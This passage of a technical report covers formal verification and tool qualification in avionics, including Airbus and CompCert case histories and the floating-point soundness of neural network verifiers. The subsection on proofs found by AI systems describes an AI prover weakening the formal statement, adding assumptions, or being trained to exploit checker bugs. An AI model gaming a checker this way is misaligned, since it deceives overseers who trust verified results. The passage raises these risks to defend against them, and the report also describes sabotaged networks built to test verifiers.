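Cofer similarly suggests qualifying a code verifier instead of a code generator, an option DO-330 discusses in FAQ D.7. At Level A, the verifier needs TQL-5 where the generator would need TQL-1, which reduces the qualification objectives from 76 to 14.

However, according to Pothon, verifying a generator's output earns credit only for objectives about the source code, whereas qualifying the generator can also earn credit for some tests of the executable object code. A verifier that compares code with a model also can't settle every source code objective, since worst-case execution time and stack usage, for example, need separate analysis.

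Pothon reports that the approach has worked for simple output such as configuration files and databases, where a team can specify exactly what the generator should produce. Code from complex design models usually needs several verification tools and some manual review. *ASTERIOS Checker* (2020) describes an industrial verifier, qualified under DO-330, that checks the output of a relatively complex generator for real-time applications, including software at the highest certification level.

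Using two unqualified tools that must agree is harder to justify. Cofer's answer on whether either tool needs qualification was "Probably". Pothon is firmer. He argues that an unqualified tool earns no credit when nobody verifies its output, and that adding more such tools doesn't change this, since "n x 0 = 0". This was his own view in 2015, after the Forum for Aeronautical Software had failed to reach a consensus. He also notes that authorities have accepted pairs of unqualified tools for simple jobs such as comparing two files.

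Pothon suggests that a team might qualify two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4, which would help when a vendor won't release its development data. The team would still have to rule out errors common to both tools.

Pothon's objection could also apply to Kind 2's comparison with JKind. The LFSC checker can confirm that the two translations agree about the property, but both translators are unqualified. Mebsout and Tinelli compare their method to DO-178C's provisions for dissimilar versions of software, but Pothon warns against simply applying the reasoning for airborne software to tools. An authority might therefore ask the team to qualify one translator or review the translated model, which is practical only if the model is small enough for a person to read.

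### Proofs found by AI systems

Once a team has a qualified checker, it seems not to matter whether an engineer, a conventional solver or an AI system found the proof. FAS's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), which is informational rather than official guidance, says that a verification tool needs no qualification if an independent check of its output also confirms the activity that the tool automates. This rule does not depend on how the tool works.

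A (*k*, φ) certificate shows why it is reasonable to check a proof instead of trusting the tool that found it. An AI system might propose *n* ≤ 5 for the counter after seeing thousands of similar programs, or it might guess, but the three checks are the same. If it proposes *n* ≤ 4, the step case fails because 4 satisfies the statement but the next value, 5, doesn't.

The team does have to control what the AI system can change. A checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, not that the statement expresses the written requirement. An AI system that could edit the formal statement might weaken it to make the proof easier, or add an assumption that rules out the difficult cases. The team should therefore give the checker approved copies of the model, property and proof rules, and accept only the proof from the AI system. This precaution also makes sense with human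 proof authors, who could make the same changes.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a bug makes a checker accept one in 1,000 invalid proofs. An engineer who submits one invalid proof is unlikely to get it accepted, but an automated system that keeps trying to prove a false property could submit 1,000 different ones. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one is accepted is about 63%. The risk is even higher if developers train the system to produce proofs that this checker accepts, because training could favour proofs that exploit the bug.

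Qualification tests based on ordinary mistakes might not reveal such a bug. A team using this kind of search could add tests with deliberately deceptive proofs, log rejected attempts, and run accepted proofs through a second, independently written checker.

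## What aircraft programmes have done with formal analysis tools

Aircraft companies had been working with formal analysis for more than twenty years by February 2017, when Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333. Most of that work was done outside DO-333. Some companies used the tools to find bugs and kept their usual reviews and tests. Airbus obtained certification credit under the older DO-178B by presenting its proofs as an alternative method of compliance. Only a few companies have publicly claimed credit under DO-333, all of them after 2017.

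Moy's word was "acknowledged", so other projects may have done similar work without making it public. Miller points out in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that industry has less need than researchers to publicise such work, and that makers of safety-critical systems routinely use proprietary tools.

### Finding bugs without claiming credit

Miller's company, Rockwell Collins, tried model checking on the mode logic of the FCS 5000, a flight control system for business and regional jets. The logic had 36 modes and 488 transitions. The team automatically translated the engineers' design model into the language of a model checker, which could then check a property in seconds. The model checker found 17 of the 26 known errors in an early version of the logic. The system's engineers thought that testing and inspection could have missed 13 of those 17, and probably would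 have missed one more.

A larger project covered the software that decides which information appears on which cockpit display, including after a component fails. The team checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. By the end, the developers were rechecking their properties after every design change.

Miller observes that formal analysis can be useful even when the modelling language has no published formal semantics. Such an analysis wouldn't count as evidence under DO-333, because the standard's first condition is a notation with mathematically defined semantics. A team looking only for bugs can ignore that condition, since it can check each counterexample against the design.

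Dassault Aviation's work on its Falcon business jets was closer to certification, but Moy and Ledinot describe it as experimental. A group there began trying formal verification in 2004, and by 2013 it was using Frama-C to prove that abnormal inputs can't violate a few hundred assertions in the flight control software, most of them limits on a variable's range. The group proved about 85% of the assertions by abstract interpretation and the rest by deductive proof.

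The proofs replaced manual analysis, because Dassault had found tests for these cases costly and inconclusive. The manual analysis took about a person-month per software release. Setting up the proofs took about as long, but engineers could then rerun them largely automatically, saving roughly a person-month on each later release. A substantial change to an algorithm could require an expert to revise the setup.

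### Credit at Airbus under DO-178B

Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus began moving formal tools from research to its development teams in 2001. The first three were Caveat, which proves properties of C functions; aiT, which bounds worst-case execution time; and Stackanalyzer, which bounds stack use. Airbus qualified all three as verification tools under DO-178B by running them on representative cases and checking the results.

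Airbus used Caveat proofs instead of unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, and later on the A350 and the A400M military transport. Because the proofs covered source code, Airbus also had to analyse the object code its compiler produced, including the effect of the compiler options. Instead of structural coverage, it used proofs and reviews to argue to the authorities that its set of properties was complete. DO-333 later called for similar evidence. Delseny of Airbus, who co-wrote two accounts of this work, was in the group that wrote DO-178C.

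Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, particularly during maintenance, but give no figure for the saving.

By 2018 Airbus was using a wider set of tools, and not all of them earned credit. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018), in *Formalise to automate*, describe their status:

| Tool | What it establishes | Status at Airbus in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat | C functions meet their low-level requirements | Used for credit; Frama-C was replacing it |
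| aiT | Upper bound on execution time | Used for credit |
| StackAnalyzer | Upper bound on stack use | Used for credit |
| Fan-C | Data and control flows match the design | Used for credit |
| Astrée | No run-time errors | Used "prior to certification" |
| Fluctuat | Bounds on rounding error | Moving from research to development teams |

Astrée's place in the table has little to do with its technical performance. Souyris and colleagues report that it could analyse 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms, provided the program belonged to the family it was specialised for. At the time, Airbus covered run-time errors through coding guidelines, tests and code reviews.

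Astrée supports the unit proofs even though it earns no certification credit of its own. The proofs assume that arithmetic never overflows and that pointers are valid and don't overlap, and Astrée checks these assumptions across the whole program. The proofs also treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, and Fluctuat bounds the resulting rounding error. If a proof shows that an output never exceeds 10 in exact arithmetic, and Fluctuat shows that rounding changes it by at most 0.001, the computed output can still reach 10.001, so the requirement has to allow for that difference.

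According to Moy, Lockheed Martin first used SPARK in 1997 for the control software of the C-130J military transport, and BAE Systems has since used it to prove critical properties of that software during maintenance. Moy counts this as use in a DO-178 context but doesn't say which tests or reviews the proofs replaced.

### From Caveat to Frama-C

By 2010 Caveat was becoming obsolete, but replacing it was slow. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes the process from the perspective of CEA, the French research organisation that developed both Caveat and Frama-C. Airbus was proving 96% of its properties automatically with Caveat, whereas Frama-C's proof plug-in, WP, proved less than 50% in a first trial in 2011.

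Airbus and CEA measured progress in automatic proof on a fixed set of modules from real software. In 2012, 35% of proofs on the worst module succeeded automatically. That rose to 81% in 2014 and 90% in 2016. By then, engineers could finish most of the remaining proofs by hand in an interactive editor. Most of the work went into simplifying formulas before passing them to the solver Alt-Ergo. CEA also found a few small bugs in Alt-Ergo.

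The new tools reached operational teams in 2017. Airbus needed about six years to change tools, even though it already had formal requirements, trained engineers and a record of accepted proofs. Aircraft stay in service for decades, so a company that relies on proofs should expect to change tools more than once.

### A proof-based process for new Airbus software

Brahmi and colleagues put verification at about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software. They say formal techniques had so far brought limited gains in efficiency, because designs were informal and engineers had to prepare the tools' inputs by hand.

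Airbus therefore redesigned the process around formal low-level requirements. Engineers write each function's contract in DCSL, an in-house language. A compiler turns the contract into either Frama-C annotations or most of a unit test, so an engineer who can't complete a proof can switch to testing without rewriting the requirement.

One published example is a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. Its contract requires it to read a hardware status register exactly once and return "busy", "error" or "OK" depending on two bits. Frama-C proved the C code correct automatically. Tools generated 78% of the design, code and unit verification data for the component that contains this function.

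Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 it hadn't met that target and had no definite measurements, though the team was confident of a 50% gain on its first two projects.

*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for the process after two years of use. About 60 developers were applying it to all three of Airbus's new avionics software products. Engineers had proved 98.5% of the products' 3,315 C functions and tested the rest. About 10% of the functions needed hand-written loop invariants, and 2.3% needed someone to finish a proof interactively. The products also contained 230 assembly routines, which the proof tools can't handle, so proofs covered about 92% of the C functions and assembly routines combined.

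The certification authority had accepted the projects' plans, and the process had become mandatory for new in-house avionics software. The acceptance is the first public sign after Moy's report that an authority had agreed to such an approach under DO-178C. An authority accepts a plan before it sees the evidence, so the projects had not yet earned certification credit by having their plans accepted.

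Joyce reported that it was not practical for a team to combine proof and testing on the same component. Airbus chooses between proof and testing for each function, and a configuration file records which functions engineers proved and which they tested to the usual structural coverage criterion.

Airbus acknowledged that developers sometimes split the software into too many small functions and sometimes wrote the code before the contract. Writing the code first could weaken the evidence, because a contract based on finished code may repeat the code's mistakes, and the proof will then succeed despite them.

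### CompCert on the ATR 42 and 72

Proofs about source code also need a trustworthy compiler. In 2009 Airbus was considering two solutions: a program that checks the result of each compilation, and a compiler proved correct once and for all. CompCert, a C compiler of the second kind, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the semantics of the source program prescribe.

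CompCert's original attraction was faster code, according to *Towards Formally Verified Optimizing Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, 2011). Airbus had compiled Level A software without optimisation so that the structure of the object code matched the source. An optimising compiler might calculate a repeated expression once and reuse the result, which makes the program faster but harder to trace line by line. CompCert's correctness proof would justify the optimised code instead, and by 2018 Airbus expected this to remove the need for the traceability analysis usually required at Level A.

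In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that its compiler had passed qualification for the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional turboprop airliners. The project says this is the first time anyone could claim credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 from using a compiler for critical avionics software. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues had named ATR's computer as one of the next two projects to use the new Airbus process.

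AbsInt sells the CompCert compiler and led its qualification, with guidance from Airbus. In *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), AbsInt says that CompCert supports the property preservation objective even when it optimises the code, so proofs about source code can replace some of the tests that show that the object code is robust and complies with its low-level requirements.

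This is the clearest public claim of credit under DO-333 so far. It addresses the difficulty that led Moy to propose running integration tests with contracts switched on. The announcements cover what an applicant can claim, but not which tests the ATR project dropped, how much it saved or the qualification level. "First" refers only to compilers, so an earlier project may have claimed DO-333 credit for another kind of tool. The evidence comes from the companies involved, and no authority seems to have published an account of the credit it granted.

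The CompCert project calls the qualification "a huge effort", which is plausible given DO-330's requirements. Under criterion 1, a compiler would need TQL-1 at Level A or TQL-2 at Level B. The correctness proof is strong evidence but doesn't cover the whole compiler. For instance, a 2023 release fixed minor issues in the front end that first processes the C code, which the proof leaves out.

### Why uptake was slow

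Moy blamed the slow start mainly on a lack of consensus about how to apply DO-333, despite the committee's efforts to explain it. Researchers at East China Normal University argued in *Formal Analysis and Verification of Airborne Software Based on DO-333* (2020) that the supplement gives too little guidance on choosing methods and tools for each objective. They worked through an example on air data software and found 16 errors. In December 2020, nine years after DO-333 came out, FAS was still clarifying which objectives apply to executable object code.

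Airbus did not need a consensus because it had already argued its case to the authorities under DO-178B. DO-333 documents Airbus's use of Caveat. Airbus's success shows that an authority can accept the approach, but a company with no such history would still have to work out its own argument.

Formal requirements are another obstacle, because somebody has to learn the notation and write them. However, a first project can take much longer than later ones. Rockwell Collins spent 308 hours per instruction when it first verified microprocessor instructions with a theorem prover, and about 38 on the next processor. Miller credits reusable libraries and experience for much of the drop, though the second processor was also simpler and its designers had made it easier to verify.

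Airbus gives each developer 12 days of training before they start, and reports that its designs have become much more rigorous. It could spread the cost of its languages and compilers over several products. A supplier with one small product would find that investment harder to justify.

Qualifying a tool adds work and expense. In TrustInSoft's *Dassault Aviation*, a customer account on the tool vendor's site, Dassault says that obtaining certification credit depends on tool qualification, which means adapting the process and paying extra. Airbus had to document and test each combination of tool options and computer, and the number of combinations had become hard to manage. Its process software now detects when an engineer is about to use a tool in a new combination and runs the qualification tests automatically.

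Proofs save less work than they might because many tests must be run anyway. Souyris and colleagues explain that DO-178 will always require checks of the real program on the real hardware. A new aircraft often has new computers as well as new software. Large software test campaigns also find faults in the hardware, so cutting those tests could leave the faults undiscovered for longer.

Adopters say that proofs can replace unit tests and code reviews, and that the savings grow each time the software changes. Airbus also moved some checks from integration testing to the unit level, such as whether a function accesses hardware registers correctly. Brahmi and colleagues reported in 2020 that projects were on schedule and had seen the expected benefits, but they published no cost figures. Another company therefore can't tell from the public record how many releases it would need to recover its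 investment.

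## Whether neural network verifiers are sound for the network that flies

A neural network is a long sequence of additions, multiplications and simple comparisons, so the methods that avionics companies use on C code in principle apply to it too. But most neural network verifiers prove theorems about a network that calculates with unlimited precision. A real computer rounds nearly every result, so a property the verifier has proved can be false for the network on the aircraft, even if the verifier has no bugs.

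### How the verifiers compute

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each layer of neurons takes its inputs from the layer before.

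A tiny network shows what the main kinds of verifier do. It has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, two neurons and an output *y*:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − 0.5)
*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose the property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 0.6. It is true, because *y* reaches at most 0.5.

**Bound propagation**, in its simplest form, is interval analysis applied layer by layer. Here *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1 and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is at most 1. The verdict is "unknown" because interval analysis ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same *x*. Many verifiers keep some of that information by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2. A ReLU never falls below half its input, so *h*₂ is at least (*x* − 0.5)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first gives *y* ≤ 0.75 for every *x*, which is tighter but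 still doesn't prove the property.

**Case splitting** proves the property by checking two cases that together cover every input. If *x* is at most 0, both neurons output 0, so *y* is 0. If *x* is at least 0, *h*₁ equals *x* and *h*₂ is at least *x* − 0.5, so *y* is at most 0.5.

Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear, so a verifier that keeps splitting ReLUs into positive and negative cases is in theory complete for ReLU networks. But *n* undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, so branch and bound splits only where the bounds are too loose.

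A verifier can also use a general solver to handle the cases. It writes the network as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, and runs a mixed-integer linear programming solver or an SMT solver to search for an input that makes *y* greater than 0.6. If the solver reports that no such input exists, the property is proved.

Leading tools mix these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs straight-line bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor and uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, combines bounds with the search techniques of SMT solvers.

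### What the soundness theorems cover

The soundness theorem for bound propagation is that the calculated range contains the exact output for every input in the set. The proof goes rule by rule, as it does for interval analysis of ordinary programs. Case splitting is sound if the cases cover the whole input set and the proof for each case is sound. Verification with a solver is sound if the constraints describe the network exactly and the solver never wrongly reports that they have no solution.

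All these theorems concern the network as a function on real numbers. They still hold for a verifier that calculates in floating point if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. But Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou among the tools that assume real arithmetic in their own calculations as well as in the network. The theorems therefore don't strictly cover those tools as implemented, even when the tools are used to verify the real-valued network.

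A verifier can report "proved" for a property that the deployed network violates. The cause can be a programming bug, rounding inside the verifier, or a difference between the deployed network and the one analysed. Better verifier code can remove only the first two causes. The third lies outside the verifier, whose answer may be correct for the network it was given.

### Programming bugs and the competition record

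Verifiers are hard to test on difficult problems because nobody knows the right answers. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported "proved" for every instance in a set of vision transformers, a type of image-processing network. No other tool found a counterexample, and the results turned out only later to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got around this by training small networks to give a wrong output at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that strong search methods couldn't find, which left 206 across 26 networks. A verifier that reports "proved" on any of those 206 instances has a bug.

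Three of the verifiers tested gave false proofs. In one configuration, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave them for all ten hidden counterexamples in two networks that use average pooling, a step that replaces each block of values with its average. Marabou's 2023 version gave false proofs for all ten in a network with a different activation function and for 19 of 20 in two vision transformers. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version gave none, though neither could handle the transformers.

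The average-pooling errors in both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library, auto_LiRPA, which treated pooling blocks as if they always sat edge to edge. When they didn't, it produced wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have fixed the bug. An applicant who ran both tools and accepted only the results on which they agreed would not have caught these errors. Teams are meant to consider this shared-library problem under DO-330's appendix on checking one tool with another.

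Passing this benchmark isn't strong evidence of soundness, because it can miss small errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged two verifiers by shrinking their bounds, and on the four networks they tried, no false proof appeared until the bounds were at least 26% smaller. When they made the verifiers skip cases at random, no false proof appeared until at least 38% of the cases were skipped.

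The annual competition offers a larger record. It has grown from eight teams in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to thirteen tools in 2026. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150. These are the results for seven of the tools:

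| Tool | "Proved" | Counterexample found | Incorrect result or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The last column counts both false proofs and violations that the tool claimed but failed to back up. Agate's developer says a late bug corrupted its counterexamples, which probably explains most of its 955. For NeuralSAT, 86 of the 94 came from one benchmark on sentence classification and the other eight from a version of SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN also made its only recorded error.

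A zero in that column doesn't show that a tool is sound, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and a tool loses points for a false "proved" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox received credit for 204 "proved" results, although it relies on sampling and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". A tool called ACT reported "proved" for all 200 instances of a vision transformer benchmark on which α,β-CROWN managed 123, and it got full marks because nobody found a counterexample. ACT's result may be a real advance, but Marabou's results looked just as good in 2023.

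Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over about two months. We can't tell from the record whether a tool built that way has fewer hidden faults than the others or just different ones. Ladner and colleagues want more rigorous soundness checks and, eventually, a requirement that tools supply proofs.

### Rounding inside the verifier

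Solvers usually work in floating point and treat very small differences as zero. Suppose a solver ignores differences below a millionth. If one layer of a network produces a value of half a millionth and the next multiplies it by ten million, the true result is 5, but the solver may treat it as 0.

Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that this weakness is exploitable. They built a network with a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger, and a complete verifier based on a mixed-integer solver reported that the network was robust. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tested the same network on a larger set of tools. Three that use an optimisation solver missed the behaviour, while those that relied on bound propagation detected it.

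Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked an ordinary network too, one that someone else had trained, by searching efficiently for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. According to Murray, the method looks for inputs that lie almost exactly on the edge of the region verified as safe, where a tiny rounding error is enough to change the outcome. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in its own calculations and in the network's.

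Rounding outward accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations, but it slows the verifier down. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound under floating point when it runs on a CPU, but they don't make that claim for GPUs, which it can also use.

### When the deployed network is a different function

Single-precision arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the next number it can hold after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore rounds back to 2²⁴, and computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. Double precision, which keeps 53 digits, gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

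Szász and colleagues use such differences to distinguish two kinds of soundness. Let *f* be the network in exact arithmetic, and suppose the property is that its output is never negative:

- A verifier has **theoretical soundness** if, whenever it reports "proved", *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every input *x* in the set.
- It has **practical soundness** if, whenever it reports "proved", every output that the deployed network could produce is at least 0, for every input in the set that the computer can represent.

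The phrase "could produce" covers cases where one input has several possible outputs. The deployment environment includes the number format, hardware, software libraries and order of operations. That order can vary from run to run when processors work in parallel.

The paper's propositions give conditions under which interval bounds that are sound in the first sense are also sound in the second, for the simplest possible case, a sum of fixed numbers. If the verifier rounds its bounds outward, the interval contains the exact sum whatever order it adds the numbers in. The lower bound is also at or below every deployed result if the verifier used the order that gives the lowest result, and the upper bound is at or above every deployed result if it used the order that gives the highest. If the deployed program always uses one known order, the verifier can be practically sound by using the same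 order.

But if the environment allows any order, there are always numbers and an order for which the interval misses a possible result. If a verifier calculates the sum above as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 in single precision, every step is exact, so its interval contains only 1. A program that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0. If the verifier had used the program's order, its interval would have run from 0 to 2 and covered both answers.

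Sorting the numbers before adding them doesn't solve the problem. The paper proves that adding from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always give the lowest result, and its authors suspect that finding the order that does is computationally intractable in general. More elaborate bounds don't help either. For a sum of fixed numbers, the straight-line bounds in CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to ordinary intervals. Zonotopes, which also track how values depend on one another, give slightly wider intervals that can still miss a result.

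To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues added a small component to a network that reads handwritten digits. The component makes the network misclassify almost everything when it detects a particular arithmetic precision or order of additions. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it processed ten images at once instead of one.

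They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it refused to certify any of them:

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| A different precision from the verifier's | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

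The four that passed the harder version were DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools built on them. The paper attributes this to luck, since these tools may use wider intervals or add numbers in a different order, and neither is guaranteed to be enough.

These networks were sabotaged, so the table doesn't show how often a network trained without sabotage would behave differently once deployed. The hardest version didn't misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, because listing every order of operations a complex system might use is very hard.

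Murray tested a formally verified program that certifies robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. The program works in exact arithmetic, so its own rounding can't cause errors. For three ordinary image networks, he found false certificates only for input changes of about two millionths or less, and none among the test images at the usual sizes of change. He then altered the networks' weights to magnify rounding errors. This barely changed their accuracy, but at the usual sizes of change, 24 certificates were now false for one network, 204 for another and 370 for the third (7.9% of its certificates). The certifier had no way to distinguish the altered networks from the originals.

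A counterexample close to the limit can be valid on one computer and invalid on another, so in 2026 the competition's organisers judged all counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If a counterexample missed the required output by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it got full points, but other tools didn't lose points for reporting "proved", so two contradictory answers could both score.

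### Fixing the order of operations

The propositions suggest a remedy in which the network is deployed in an environment that always performs the same operations in the same order, and the verifier follows that sequence exactly. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. Airborne software suits this remedy better than most software, since a program that runs on a single processor core can perform its operations in a fixed order.

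The verifier would need that order, but most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX, which describes the layers and not the sequence of individual additions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting mismatch the implementation gap and lists several other things that can change the arithmetic after verification. For example, the software may merge two layers into one to save time, or choose a different algorithm for the same layer depending on the workload.

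### Fixed-point arithmetic

Another option is to replace floating point with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole-number multiple of a small step, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of addition doesn't matter as long as every running total fits in the available bits. For example, in 32-bit integers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in any order.

Multiplication still needs rounding, because the product of two multiples of 1/256 usually isn't a multiple of 1/256. If a program rounds each of 1,000 products to the nearest step before adding them, the total can be wrong by almost 2. If it adds the full products first and rounds once at the end, the error is at most 1/512, or about 0.002. Either way, a verifier can calculate the maximum error, which is why Szász and colleagues mention fixed point as a path to practical soundness.

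Most existing verifiers use real-number methods and don't support integer networks, which need other methods, such as SMT solvers that reason about individual bits. *NNV3*, the latest version of a verifier from Vanderbilt University, handles part of the problem by treating the rounding of the stored weights as a small unknown change to each weight (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026). With changes as large as those from 8-bit rounding in one layer, it proved 69 of 100 images safe, compared with 13 for an earlier method. But *NNV3* doesn't yet model the network's fixed-point calculations, so its proofs apply to a network that adds and multiplies exactly.

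### Verifying the C code

A team could instead translate the network into C and use a software verifier that models floating-point arithmetic. The analysis would then cover the number format and the order of operations in the source code, but the team would still need evidence that compilation preserves the verified properties.

Such tools can find problems that do not appear in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides *x* by 1 + |*x*|. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as *x* rises. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a very slightly larger input gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994.

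They tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the rest. So about one definite answer in five was wrong, although the tools differed widely and this figure doesn't separate false proofs from false alarms. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference.

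The tools are improving, and some improved a lot after an earlier version of the benchmark came out in 2023. But for now, a C version of a network is more useful as an exact record of what to analyse than as something these tools can prove safe.

### A margin for rounding

The remaining reply is to keep verifying the network in exact arithmetic, but to prove slightly more than the property requires. For example, if rounding can never change the output by more than *E*, a proof that the exact output is always greater than *E* shows that the deployed network's output is always positive.

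Murray builds on a standard bound for *E*. Suppose a neuron adds *n* products whose absolute values sum to *S*. Whatever order the computer uses, the result differs from the exact one by at most γₙ × *S*, where

γₙ = (1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1

and *u* is the largest relative error in a single operation. For single precision, *u* is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. There is also a minute extra term for numbers close to zero.

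For the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, *n* is 3 and *S* is about 33.5 million, so the bound is about 6. The exact answer is 1, so the computed answer could be anywhere from −5 to 7, a wide range that includes both 0 and 1.

The bound is more useful for a typical neuron, whose terms are small. With 1,000 terms and an absolute sum of 100, γₙ is about 0.00006 and the error is at most about 0.006. If a verifier has proved that the exact output is at least 0.01, the deployed output is at least about 0.004 and the property still holds. If it has proved only that the exact output is at least 0.001, the deployed output could be as low as about −0.005, so the proof no longer guarantees the property, though it might still hold.

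The number format makes an enormous difference to the same sum:

| Format | *u* | Largest error for 1,000 terms with absolute sum 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16-bit) | 2⁻¹¹ | About 63 |
| Single precision (32-bit) | 2⁻²⁴ | About 0.006 |
| Double precision (64-bit) | 2⁻⁵³ | About 0.00000000001 |

The value used for the absolute sum has to be an upper limit that holds for every input in the set, not just the sum for one test input. Errors also build up from layer to layer. In Murray's analysis, each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly the most that its weights can stretch a vector, then adds its own rounding error. If every layer doubled the incoming error and added 0.006, the error limit would be 0.018 after two layers, which exceeds the margin of 0.01, and about 6.1 after ten. Without the doubling, the limit after ten layers would be 0.06.

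Murray put a margin of this kind into a certifier based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. These are the percentages of test inputs it certified in single precision for four of his six networks:

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding margin | With margin tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
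| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The last column uses a double-precision run of the same network to measure its values and rounding errors, which gives a smaller margin than worst-case limits alone. In half precision the certifier couldn't certify anything. It also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found earlier, including those for the altered networks.

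Murray also counts DeepPoly and DeepZ among the tools that are sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues found that both missed two of the hidden behaviours. The tools missed one because they were running in 64-bit arithmetic and the behaviour appeared in 32-bit. The other involved the order of additions, and missing it suggests that the tools allow for rounding in one order but not in every order. A version of DeepPoly that accounts for single-precision rounding certified almost nothing on four of the five networks on which Murray compared it with his own tool.

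The margin is valid only if the network never overflows, which Murray's method checks layer by layer. The computer must also round each operation to the nearest representable number, and the activation function must not add any rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of tanh. Murray proved his theory in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), but the certifier is an unverified Python program that handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

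"Any order" means any order of the same additions. Some graphics libraries speed up image-processing layers with algorithms that calculate different intermediate values, so a bound on the original sum doesn't cover them. Murray leaves merged operations, hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work. To rely on the margin, an applicant would have to keep these off the aircraft or work out a separate error bound for each.

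## Proof certificates and verified checkers for neural network verifiers

When Marabou gave false proofs about vision transformers in 2023, no other tool found a counterexample and there was no written proof to inspect. Proof certificates, which already exist for model checkers, would let a separate program check each "proved" result. They can expose programming bugs in a neural network verifier and rounding errors in its solver, but can't show that the network on the aircraft computes the same function as the network in the proof.

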